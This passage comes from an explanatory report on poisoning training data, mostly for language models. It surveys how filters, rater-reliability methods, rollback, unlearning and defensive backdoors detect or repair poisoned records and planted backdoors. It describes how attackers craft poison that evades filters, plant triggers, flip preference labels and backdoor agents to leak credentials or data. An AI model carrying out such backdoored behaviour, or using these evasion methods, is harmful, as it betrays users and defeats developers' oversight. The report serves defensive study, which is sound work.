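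The researchers acknowledge that flipping 30 per cent of the labels is a severe test. When they flipped 5 per cent in smaller experiments on three datasets, every version with the penalty ended further from the clean model than plain DPO did. If an attack is small, the defence could therefore do more harm than the attack. The researchers also tried a small neural network on top of the fixed encoder and got similar results for large attacks, but they didn't train a full language model.

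### The closest test on language models

The closest evidence comes from *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), which applied partition voting to preference data. The researchers tuned 20 copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, each on a different part of the data, and the copies then voted on every token of the answer. The attack, taken from Fu and colleagues' benchmark, manipulated 10 per cent of the preference data to make a model mention a chosen name or subject.

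| Target | One model | Vote of 20 models |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 9.1% | 0% |
| Trump | 35.7% | 1.5% |
| Starbucks | 24.3% | 1.6% |

These attack success rates were measured when the models usually picked the most likely word. When the models chose words more randomly, the single model's rates rose to between 16 and 47 per cent, while the vote's stayed below 3 per cent.

The certificate can't explain this result, because a vote of 20 models can guarantee a token against at most ten changed records, far fewer than a tenth of a preference dataset. Splitting the data probably left each model with about the same fraction of poisoned records but only a twentieth as many of them, which may have been too few to learn the behaviour from. The vote would also suppress a name that each model mentioned only some of the time, since most models would have to choose it at the same point.

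This test covered only preference tuning, on a model with 1 billion parameters, which is tiny by the standards of late 2026. Applying the method to pretraining would require training 20 models from scratch, each on a twentieth of the text, and running all of them for every answer. None of the experiments in this section included this, so robust aggregation remains unproven against poison in the pretraining data of a large language model.

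## Can poisoned records be detected before training?

Filters catch many careless attacks, but they often miss poisoned records that resemble honest ones. When poison is rare, even an accurate filter can discard far more honest records than poisoned ones.

Suppose a collection of a million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and a filter catches 95 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest ones. It removes about 238 poisoned documents and 9,998 honest ones, so only 2.3 per cent of the documents it removes are poisoned. About 12 poisoned documents remain.

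Twelve poisoned documents may be harmless, since even 100 were too few to plant the gibberish backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment. But an attacker who anticipates the filter can plant 5,000, of which about 250 will get through. The filter therefore forces the attacker to plant 20 times as many documents, which matters less if the attacker can automate the work. When poison is common, a much larger share of what the filter flags is poisoned. If 10 per cent of a product's ratings are false, for example, so are 91 per cent of the ratings that the same filter flags.

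Losing 1 per cent of the honest documents does little harm to a pretraining developer, because developers already discard most web text. When Zhang and colleagues ran raw web pages through three public filtering pipelines, between 0.2 and 15.3 per cent of the pages remained, partly because only 28 per cent were in English. The harm depends on which documents the filter removes. It could remove every document in a dialect that makes up 1 per cent of the collection while the overall rate of false flags stayed at about 1 per cent. A developer can check for this by measuring the rate separately for each language or group.

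People could also read the flagged documents and put the honest ones back. At a minute each, that would take about 170 hours. Language models are faster but may be poor substitutes. When three people judged whether Poison Fountain documents contained errors, their agreement was 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For six language models, agreement with the human verdicts ranged from 0.16 to 0.57.

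### Records that look out of place

Content filters need only the records themselves. The simplest kind turns each record into numbers, such as word counts, and flags any record whose numbers are far from the average. It should catch an email stuffed with tens of thousands of dictionary words, but it cannot detect a false statement in a well-written page.

Other filters use a model's internal representations, the numbers it computes from a record on the way to an answer. Records that share a trigger may all shift these numbers in the same direction. A method called spectral signatures finds the direction in which the representations vary most and removes the records furthest along it, much as SEVER does with gradients. The developer needs a trained model to compute the representations, so they may first have to train a trial model on the suspect data.

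Rare poisoned records are hard to detect by their effect on variance. In the SEVER example, false records 10 standard deviations from the average doubled the variance when they made up 1 per cent of the data. If only 250 records in a million are poisoned, the same shift raises the variance by 2.5 per cent. To double it, they would need to be about 63 standard deviations from the average.

*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) points out that distance filters and representation filters both assume poisoned records lie far from clean ones. Attackers can craft poisoned records that lie close to clean ones, however, and several such filters failed against Draganov and colleagues' Phantom Transfer attack.

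The filters that developers apply to web text mostly measure quality, which is a poor guide to truth. Zhang and colleagues scored Poison Fountain's text with a classifier used to build DCLM, a public training collection. They found that 42.6 per cent of the poisoned text scored high enough to be kept, compared with 11.2 per cent of real English pages. Formatting can matter more than meaning. In another test, they generated pages of nonsense like those some websites use to trap crawlers. The filters for FineWeb, another public collection, kept 16.4 per cent of the pages when paragraphs had no full stops at the end and 91.9 per cent when they did.

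Poisoned records from attacks that researchers have shown to work also survive filtering. Zhang and colleagues ran three published attacks through public pipelines, and the survival rate of the poisoned records was always within 6.4 percentage points of the rate for their clean originals. In one attack, a rare trigger word made film reviews less predictable, and a filter that measures predictability removed 3.4 percentage points more of the poisoned reviews than of the clean ones. The public text pipelines don't include that filter. Graf and colleagues likewise found little difference when they compared pages with injected comments, 5.5 per cent of which survived filtering, to pages with natural comments, 7.2 per cent of which survived.

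In *Winter Soldier* (2025), an off-the-shelf quality classifier gave a low rating to every pretraining record crafted to teach a model a secret response indirectly. The researchers had not tried to disguise the records, so this shows only that a developer can easily stop an undisguised version of the attack.

### Poison built to pass the filters

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested what happens when the attacker plans for the filter. They used five outlier filters that were standard at the time, each of which removed the most suspicious 5 per cent of records in each class:

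- The first measured the distance from the centre of the class.
- The second measured that distance only along the line between the two class centres.
- The third trained a model on all the data and removed the records with the highest loss.
- The fourth removed records that didn't fit the main directions in which the data vary.
- The fifth measured the distance to a record's fifth-nearest neighbour.

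None of the earlier attacks they tried could get past these filters.

The new attacks put many poisoned records in almost the same place. A record with five near-copies beside it has close neighbours, so it passes the fifth filter. The copies also pull the model and the main directions of variation towards themselves, which helps them pass the third and fourth filters. The two filters based on class centres are harder to distort, because a small share of poison barely moves a centre. To pass those, the attacks search for the most damaging records within the permitted distance.

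An attacker can cluster the poisoned records with almost no loss of effect. Koh and colleagues proved that for two common kinds of linear classifier, whatever an attacker can achieve with many different records, they can also achieve with copies of just two, one in each class. This holds if the region the filter permits is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A rule against exact duplicates would not help much, since the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy.

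Adding poisoned records equal to 3 per cent of the clean data raised a spam filter's error rate from 3 to 24 per cent and a film review classifier's from 12 to 29 per cent. The attacks hardly affected a model that told handwritten 1s from 7s, which are easy to separate. The attacker had large advantages, including knowledge of the clean training data, the test data and the training method. A person might have spotted the false emails, since their word counts need not match any real sentence.

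The filters were still worth having, since the limit on distance bounded the damage that any one record could do.

### Tests on preferences and fine-tuning data

Filtering preference data is harder because both answers in a poisoned comparison can be ordinary. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tested four detectors on poisoned comparisons between generated images. The table shows the share of poisoned pairs each detector caught when it wrongly flagged 1 or 5 per cent of clean pairs. Flagging pairs at random would catch 1 or 5 per cent of the poisoned pairs, respectively.

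| What the detector looked for | Caught at 1% false flags | Caught at 5% false flags |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred image far from typical ones | 6.4% | 23.8% |
| Preferred image easy to isolate from the rest | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Low reward score for the preferred image | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Preferred image scored little higher, or lower, than the other | 1.1% | 4.5% |

Among 10,000 comparisons with 100 poisoned, the best detector at the looser setting would remove 24 poisoned pairs and 495 honest ones.

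Filtering out honest records can harm the model. In an early experiment, *RLHFPoison* (2023), an attacker flipped preference labels to make a language model write longer answers. Removing the 5 per cent of examples with the highest loss weakened the attack, but the model also gave more harmful answers. The filter may have removed honest judgements about safety that were hard for the model to learn.

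*SAFER* (2025) breaks a reward model's internal representations into features that people can interpret, then uses the safety-related ones to pick out suspect judgements. Attackers can use the same method to find the labels that would do the most damage if flipped.

Results on fine-tuning data vary widely. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) applied three text anomaly detectors to the instructions, the responses and both together, and had a language model judge each example's quality. Most of these configurations found none of the poisoned examples, which read like normal examples on the subject.

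By contrast, *TraceGuard* (2026) caught an average of 98.4 per cent of poisoned records across 19 datasets that combine text with other media, and at least 90 per cent on each one. It compares how different features rank each record. Three rival filters caught between 7 and 47 per cent. TraceGuard also wrongly flagged 5.4 per cent of clean records. That rate may be acceptable when poison is common, but a collection of a million documents with 250 poisoned ones would lose about 54,000 clean documents. The 19 datasets were fixed in advance, so these figures don't show how well TraceGuard would work against an attacker who designed records to evade it.

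### Does the record make the model worse?

A developer can also test whether training on a record would worsen the model's performance on a trusted reference set, which people have checked. Suppose the reference set for the small spam filter includes a pill advertisement, correctly labelled as spam, which the filter gives a spam probability of 0.6. In a new record, a similar advertisement is labelled as legitimate. One training step on this record would lower the weight of "pills" by 0.6*η* and raise the loss on the trusted advertisement by about 0.6 × 0.4 × *η* = 0.24*η*, so the developer would reject the record.

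This test misses harm that doesn't affect the filter's results on the trusted reference messages. Records that make the filter treat a made-up word as a sign of legitimate email have no effect on the loss on those messages if none of them contains the word. Nelson and colleagues' defence missed attacks aimed at a single future email for the same reason.

A single record's effect can also be too small to detect. On 1,000 trusted messages, accuracy can change only in steps of 0.1 percentage points, so a record may appear harmless even if a hundred like it would do serious damage. It helps to measure the loss, which changes smoothly, and to test all the records from one account together.

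*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) describes a defence for models that summarise documents. The defence first finds the training examples with the most influence on the model, then checks whether each example's summary reverses the document's sentiment or states facts that the document doesn't support.

Combining tests can spare many honest records. Suppose a developer adds a second filter as accurate as the one in the opening example and removes only documents that both flag. If the filters' errors were independent, the developer would remove about 226 poisoned documents and 100 honest ones, so 69 per cent of the removed documents would be poisoned, but 24 poisoned documents would remain instead of 12. Real filters rarely make independent errors, since an unusual honest document is likely to fail more than one test.

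### Estimating which raters are reliable

When several raters answer the same questions, a developer can estimate how reliable each one is without knowing the right answers. The standard method comes from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), which developed it for errors in patient records. The method starts with provisional answers, such as the majority's, and estimates each rater's error rates by comparing the rater's answers with them. It then recalculates the answers, giving reliable raters more weight, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

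In the simplest case, with two equally common answers, a rater who is right with probability *a* gets a weight of ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)). The weight is 2.2 for someone who is right 90 per cent of the time and zero for someone who guesses. Someone who is right only 10 per cent of the time gets −2.2, so the method reverses that person's answers and loses no information. It therefore works well against a minority of raters who always lie.

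The method is much weaker against raters who lie selectively. Tahmasebian et al. warn in *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning* that attackers can answer most questions correctly to earn trust and lie only about their targets. Suppose two attackers answer 95 of 100 questions correctly. Each gets a weight of about 2.9, while an honest rater who is right 75 per cent of the time gets 1.1. On the other five questions, the two attackers together outweigh five honest raters, although they would have lost a simple majority vote.

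Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, optimised such an attack on ratings of sentiment from −100 to 100. The data came from 38 honest workers, with 10 rating each text. They added four malicious workers to a system that gives more weight to workers whose ratings are close to the consensus. The average error rose to 93.69. If this is the squared error their attack maximises, the typical shift was about 10 points.

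Fang and colleagues also tested two defences, and both substantially reduced the error. One split the workers into groups and took the median of the groups' weighted averages. The other estimated each worker's influence on the result and removed those who appeared malicious.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method of preference tuning for language models that estimates the raters' reliability and the true preferences together, then gives more weight to comparisons with reliable support. The method requires several people to judge the same pair of answers, but a thumbs-up in a private chatbot conversation is usually the only rating available.

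### Accounts that act alike and sudden bursts

Attackers who control several accounts may be detectable because their accounts agree too often. Two honest raters who are each right 80 per cent of the time and make mistakes independently should agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of yes-or-no questions. If two accounts agree on 98 per cent, they may belong to the same person. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* uses such correlations to identify large numbers of cooperating attackers. The test works only if the accounts have answered enough of the same questions, and it can flag honest people with the same tastes or training. Attackers can lower the agreement between their accounts by adding random disagreements, as fake film profiles do with random filler ratings.

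*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* describes a test for Chatbot Arena that compares each user's votes with those expected from honest users and flags voting patterns that would arise less than 1 per cent of the time. The test caught attackers who voted at random whenever their target model was absent, but attackers who followed the public ranking in those votes easily escaped detection.

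The researchers then tried publishing a slightly altered ranking, so that anyone who copied it would stand out. Larger alterations made attackers easier to catch but the published ranking less accurate. A 1 per cent threshold also flags about 1,000 of every 100,000 honest voters.

Looking for bursts of ratings requires only timestamps. If a film normally gets five ratings a day, random variation is about two ratings either way, so 50 extra ratings in one day stand out clearly. If the attacker spreads those 50 ratings over a hundred days, they add only half a rating a day. A burst can also come from honest users, for example when a film appears on television.

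### When a filter silences people

Methods based on agreement treat unusual opinions as errors. Suppose a tenth of raters belong to a group that finds a certain phrase insulting, and everyone else thinks it harmless. The Dawid–Skene method counts that group's answers about the phrase as mistakes, and so gives its members' answers less weight on other questions too.

Developers sometimes avoid such filters for this reason. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers decided in 2022 not to select raters by agreement, although they banned a few whose work was very poor. They hoped that more diverse data would be about as useful for the money as a smaller, more heavily checked set.

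Another option is to test whether people answer consistently. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) recommend checks such as asking someone the same question twice. Someone with a steady minority opinion passes such a check, but so does an attacker who gives the same false answer every time.

Even this kind of filtering can change what a model learns. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority judgement of whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The ratings shifted because the inconsistent answers leaned in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many of these answers reflected no real preference, so removing them would be an improvement. A developer who removes raters to stop an attack should still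 check whose opinions this excludes.

### Measures that don't judge content

Provenance records show where each item came from, when the developer collected it and what it contained then. They matter most for datasets that list web addresses instead of storing the content, because an attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and put new material there. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) simulated this by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent of a dataset of image–caption pairs. The resulting model misclassified a chosen image 60 per cent of the time.

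The proposed defence is an integrity check, in which the dataset's maker publishes a digital fingerprint of each item so that anyone who downloads the item can reject it if the fingerprint has changed. This stops substitutions but not poison that was there from the start. It also rejects items with harmless changes, such as resized images.

Fingerprints are little use against Poison Fountain, which generates new text for each request. Source records would have worked better on the archived captures, which all came from the developer's own address. But other websites can pass on the same feed from their own addresses.

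Waiting before using new records gives people time to notice false ones. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* studied Wikipedia, which published English snapshots twice a month by copying articles in a predictable order. An attacker could insert a falsehood shortly before an article was copied, and it would stay in the snapshot even if editors soon removed it from the article. From past edits, the researchers estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5 per cent of English articles. In other languages, the share ranged from about 1 to 25 per cent. These estimates ignore edit limits and bans, which would reduce them.

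A short delay would not help much. About 35 per cent of the corrections took more than 30 minutes and 32 per cent more than an hour, so waiting another half-hour would have caught only a few more false edits. A longer delay could catch more but would leave the model with older data. Delay is also less useful for private chatbot feedback, which nobody else can see and correct.

Rate limits and identity checks raise the attacker's costs. The Chatbot Arena study calculates the cost of accounts by dividing the number of actions by the limit per account, rounding up, and multiplying by the price of an account. Moving the fifth-placed model to first took 206,000 prompts, which would require 2,060 accounts at 100 prompts each or 10,300 accounts at 20 each. The researchers suggest that operators could set the limit at the median user's activity, but half of honest users would then reach it. Requiring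 a login, email address or phone number makes each account more expensive. It may also change who takes part and how they vote, and an attacker with enough money can still pay real people. The study assessed these measures with a cost model and did not test them on the live site.

Developers can also use a trusted reference set to check raters, by hiding questions with known answers among their tasks. If a rater lies on a random 5 per cent of tasks, 20 hidden questions have a 64 per cent chance of catching at least one lie. If the rater lies only about one company, hidden questions that don't mention that company won't catch the lies.

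Developers can also change how they use the records. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) found poisoned preferences hard to detect, but the attack was less effective when the reward model and the language model learned from separate data. Graf and colleagues rewrote web text with a language model before training. This removed the signal from gibberish and instruction-repeating attacks, but about two thirds of the planted false or biased claims survived.

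## Can a poisoned model be repaired?

A developer who knows which records are bad can repair a model by retraining it without them. If the developer knows only when the attack began, returning to a copy saved before then may be enough. A developer who knows only what the model does wrong can train against that behaviour, but other planted behaviours may remain. A developer who only suspects a backdoor has to rely on methods that have worked in small experiments, and has no sure way to check whether they worked.

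### Training again, in whole or in part

Deleting a poisoned record from the training data does not change a model that has already been trained on it. The developer can't undo the record's effect by subtracting its gradient update, because that update changed the parameters used to compute every later one. Retraining from scratch without the record removes its influence but takes about as much computation as the original training.

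Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a method that reduces the computation needed for retraining if the developer prepares for it. As in certified voting, the developer splits the data into groups, here called shards, and trains a separate model on each, so a bad record affects only one model. Within each shard, the developer adds the data in slices and saves the model before adding each one, so retraining can start from the model saved just before the slice that contains the bad record. For a single record, slicing saves at most a third of the shard's retraining computation on average. Each stage also trains on all the earlier slices, so the late stages take the most computation, and they nearly always need repeating.

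On a dataset of shopping records, removing eight records was 4.6 times as fast as full retraining and lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. On 1.28 million photographs, removing 39 records was only 1.36 times as fast as full retraining, and the share of images with the right label among the model's top five predictions fell by 19 percentage points. Starting each model from a pretrained network can greatly reduce that loss of accuracy.

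Bourtoule and colleagues designed the method for people who want their personal data deleted, and deliberately left out poisoning. An attacker may leave many more records to remove than a deletion request would cover. If *K* bad records fall at random into *S* shards, the expected share of shards to retrain is 1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*K*. With 20 shards and 60 bad records, that is about 95 per cent.

### Going back to a saved model

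Developers usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. If the model learns from records in the order they arrive, the developer can load the last checkpoint from before the attack and continue with clean records. The developer doesn't need to identify each bad record if they are willing to discard everything from the suspect period or source. OpenAI did a similar rollback when it returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o, although no attacker was involved.

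Rollback saves little retraining when the bad records are scattered through the training data. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, calculates that with *m* bad records at random positions in a single pass through the data, the developer has to repeat about *m*/(*m* + 1) of the training, even with a checkpoint saved just before the first bad record.

The table shows roughly how much of the original training each method would repeat, with 20 shards and no slices.

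| Poisoned records | Retrain from scratch | Return to a checkpoint | Retrain affected shards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 5% |
| 20, scattered | 100% | 95% | 64% |
| 250, scattered | 100% | 99.6% | nearly 100% |
| 250, all in the last tenth of training | 100% | 10% | nearly 100% |
| 250, all from a source kept in one shard | 100% | 99.6% | 5% |

For 250 records, the order and grouping of the data matter more than the method. A developer could put all the least trusted sources in one shard, and an attacker who used only those sources would then also control at most one vote.

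Abdullah X tested rollback on language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The system logged the order of the records, the random seeds and the learning rates, then repeated the training without the unwanted records. The result was identical, bit for bit, to that of a separate run that gave those records zero weight. But repeating the largest model's training run with a random 5 per cent of the records removed took 3,136 seconds, almost as long as the original run's 3,183. Any run that starts from a point before the attack and uses only clean records will repair poisoning, even without such an exact match.

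### Later records may be tainted too

Records collected after an attack can carry its effects even if nobody falsified them. In the patrol model described earlier, 20 false records raised the red area's average share to 75 per cent. Once the collection has grown to 4,000 records, deleting those 20 lowers the share only to 74.9 per cent. To undo the damage, the developer would have to discard or reweight the records that patrols have produced since the attack.

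In the bandit example, deleting the 20 false failures for option A is enough to repair the model. A's estimated success rate returns from 6/30 to 6/10, and the records of B collected in the meantime are still accurate. Each estimate is an average, so extra trials only make it more precise. Extra patrols do distort the patrol model, because there the number of records is the evidence.

A language model can pass damage on to models trained on its outputs. Huang and colleagues cite work by Boisvert and colleagues in which an attacker poisoned what a "teacher" agent observed, and a student model trained on the teacher's records learned to leak data. A developer who rolls back a poisoned model but trains on its saved answers may reintroduce the problem. Phantom Transfer showed that such answers can be hard to find by reading them, so developers need to log which version of a model produced each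 record.

### Unlearning when every bad record is known

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain records. Developers hope to do this with much less computation than retraining requires. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) describes a method that uses the few checkpoints developers normally keep to undo the effect of chosen data, without special preparation during training.

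Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods and found that none could undo every attack. The conditions were generous, since each method received every poisoned record and could use up to 10 per cent of the computation spent on the original training. The models were an image network trained on 50,000 small photographs and GPT-2, an old language model with 355 million parameters, which was fine-tuned on film reviews. The attacks lowered overall accuracy, caused mistakes on particular images, or planted a backdoor in the review classifier.

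The table shows the image network's accuracy after an attack on general performance that altered 1,250 photographs, or 2.5 per cent.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Poisoned, no repair | 69.6% |
| Trained further on the remaining records | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which pushes the model away from its old answers on the bad records | 84.2% |
| Last layers trained further on the remaining records | 63.8% |
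| Last layers retrained from scratch | 43.3% |
| Gradient steps reversed on the bad records | 10.0% |
| Retrained without the bad records | 89.2% |

Further training on the remaining records recovered 87 per cent of the lost accuracy. But it typically failed against attacks on particular images, because the remaining photographs contain little that would correct the errors those attacks cause. *MUBox* (2025), a separate benchmark, also found that success varied greatly with the type of attack and its setting.

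Reversing the gradient steps left the network guessing at random among ten classes. The steps may have kept growing, as they do in the small spam filter. Suppose a poisoned record labels a message as legitimate and the filter gives the message a spam probability *p*. A reversed step raises the weight of each word in the message by *ηp*, which raises *p* and makes the next step larger. The steps continue after the poison's effect is gone, so a word that the filter had weighted too low as a sign of spam soon gets a weight that is far too high. Ordinary training steps shrink as the model fits a record.

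Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why unlearning fails. Poisoned records move a model further than ordinary ones do, so a method limited to a few steps may stop before it has undone the change. They also move the model in directions in which the gradients of clean records barely move it. An example is a change to the weight of a made-up word that no honest message contains. The researchers checked both ideas only in linear and logistic regression, so the evidence for whole neural networks is indirect.

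### When only some of the bad records are known

Even full retraining can fail if the developer misses some of the poison. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) created a backdoor by putting a small white patch on 500 of 50,000 training photographs and giving them all the same label. They removed between 10 and 100 per cent of the poisoned images and retrained the network from scratch. Retraining did not improve results on images with the patch when they had removed less than 80 per cent of the poison. At 80 per cent, the 100 poisoned images that remained were only 0.2 per cent of the data.

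Retraining removes the backdoor only if the poisoned records still in the data are too few to plant it again. In Souly and colleagues' gibberish attack, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. If a developer found and removed 60 per cent of the 250, 100 would remain, and retraining would probably work. If the attacker had planted 5,000, removing the same share would leave 2,000, which would probably be enough to plant the backdoor again.

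Retraining worked better against swapped labels. When Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs, the network improved steadily as they removed more of the swapped records. Correctly labelled cats and dogs contradict the swapped ones, but the clean data has no photographs with the patch to contradict its false label.

One unlearning method, selective synaptic dampening, removed the patch backdoor when only 10 per cent of the poisoned images had been identified. It estimates how much each parameter matters for the known bad records compared with the rest of the data, then shrinks the parameters with the highest ratios. This works when a backdoor depends heavily on a few parameters. The highest ratios were about 800 for the patch but below 200 for the swapped labels, where the method repaired nothing.

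The method also lowered ordinary accuracy on the ten-class photographs by about 9 percentage points. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) developed a version that reduced the average accuracy loss in their tests from 5.68 to 1.41 per cent. However, the patch is one of the simplest backdoors, and an attacker who expected this defence might try to spread the behaviour over more parameters.

### When only the behaviour is known

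A developer who knows both the trigger and the behaviour can usually remove a backdoor quickly. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, removed one in 20 training steps. About 200 of the training texts, or 1 per cent, contained the trigger followed by an ordinary continuation. Huang and colleagues stopped a known backdoor from working at all in 37 of 40 runs, and in the other three it still worked 1 or 2 per cent of the time.

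Training without the trigger has less predictable results. Training against the behaviour almost eliminated the switch to German in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but in *Sleeper Agents* it may have taught models to recognise the trigger better. A developer can also block a harmful action in the surrounding software, for example by preventing an agent from sending out credential files. This limits the harm from that action but leaves the backdoor in the model.

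### Removing a backdoor nobody has found

If removing one backdoor also disturbs others, a developer could plant a harmless one and then remove it to disturb any others in the model. Huang and colleagues used this method on their agent. They first added the second, "defensive" backdoor described earlier, then trained the agent to behave normally when it saw that backdoor's trigger.

The first step alone erased the original backdoor in about 56 per cent of 115 experiments. Of the backdoors that survived, 19 now set off the defensive backdoor's action, 10 were weaker and 15 still worked. These add up to 44, but a 56 per cent erasure rate would leave about 51, so the published figures don't quite agree.

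Removing the defensive backdoor then eliminated almost all the original backdoors that had survived. In 35 of the 40 runs reported in detail, the original backdoor's attack success rate ended below 5 per cent. This happened in 21 of 22 runs when the agent learned to ignore the defensive trigger and carry on with the task, but in only 14 of 18 when it learned to announce the trigger and refuse the harmful action. Learning to ignore the trigger lowered performance on ordinary tasks by about 4 percentage points.

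Adding a defensive backdoor is less effective if the attacker has planted several backdoors. In models with two to four, it erased only 36 per cent of them. Removing the defensive backdoor afterwards still brought the success rate of the original backdoors below 5 per cent in 19 of 21 cases.

The repair may have been easier because each backdoor made the agent announce its trigger, with a phrase such as "Magic location detected!", before it acted. A real attacker has no reason to include this announcement. The original and defensive backdoors shared the pattern of announcing a trigger and then carrying out a fixed task, so training against one example may have weakened the whole pattern.

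Bouger and colleagues found a similar but less consistent effect in six language models from three families. Each model had eight backdoors, which the researchers removed one at a time. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German, or to upper or lower case, also suppressed one that switched it to French. Removing a backdoor that made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" hardly affected the French one, and the "BOB" backdoor mostly survived when others were removed. Training for the same time on text without triggers had no effect on the backdoors, so ordinary forgetting can't explain the result.

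Removing one learned behavior can also weaken others learned at an earlier stage of training. During its original pretraining, one model family had learned two such behaviors, switching to French and switching to German. Removing either one removed the other. Bouger and colleagues later added a lower-case backdoor, and removing it weakened both language switches.

Every trigger in this study consisted of three unusual words in the middle of a text. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore such strings, so the method might not remove a backdoor triggered by a company's name or a date. The two studies suggest that planting a backdoor and then removing it is a reasonable extra precaution, but they don't show that this would remove another backdoor designed to survive the process.

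### How to tell whether a repair worked

A model that behaves well on ordinary inputs may still have a backdoor, because the test may not have included its trigger. Bouger and colleagues found a measure that predicted well whether removing one backdoor would also remove another. It compares the internal changes caused by removing the first with those needed to remove the second. But developers can calculate it only after removing the second backdoor using inputs that contain its trigger, so they can't use it to confirm that an unknown backdoor is gone.

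Standard audits of unlearning check whether the model has a suspiciously low loss on the deleted records. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that most unlearning methods did well in this audit even though the poison's influence remained. They built a more sensitive audit by adding secret random noise to some training images. After unlearning, they measured how strongly the model's response to each original image aligned with the noise that had been added to it. If the noise had left no trace, these alignment scores would average zero with a standard deviation of 1.

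In one test with 750 such images, the average had a magnitude of 0.35 before unlearning and 0.23 afterwards, so about two thirds of the trace remained. Chance alone would typically produce an average of about 0.04. The audit needs no extra models and takes about a minute or less, but the developer has to plant the noise before training. It tests whether an unlearning method works but does not directly measure the influence of an attacker's records.

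A developer could test a repair by planting one known backdoor in each of 20 copies of the model, repairing the copies and counting how many backdoors survive. If none survived, the true survival rate for backdoors of that kind could still be as high as 14 per cent, because at that rate there is about a 5 per cent chance that all 20 would be erased (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). An attacker's backdoor may also be of a different kind, in which case this estimate may not apply to it. Planting all 20 in one copy would change the test, because Huang and colleagues found that backdoors planted together are harder to erase.

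Inspecting a model's internals doesn't yet show for certain whether a repair has worked. Huang and colleagues found traces of the original trigger inside their repaired agent by showing it that trigger. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't run this test.

The best available evidence that a model has been repaired is a log of how the repaired version was made. Abdullah X notes that a model's parameters alone can't prove that it never used a particular record. A log can show which checkpoint the developer started from and which records the model learned from afterwards. But if the attack began before that checkpoint, the developer started from a model that was already poisoned, even if the log is perfect.
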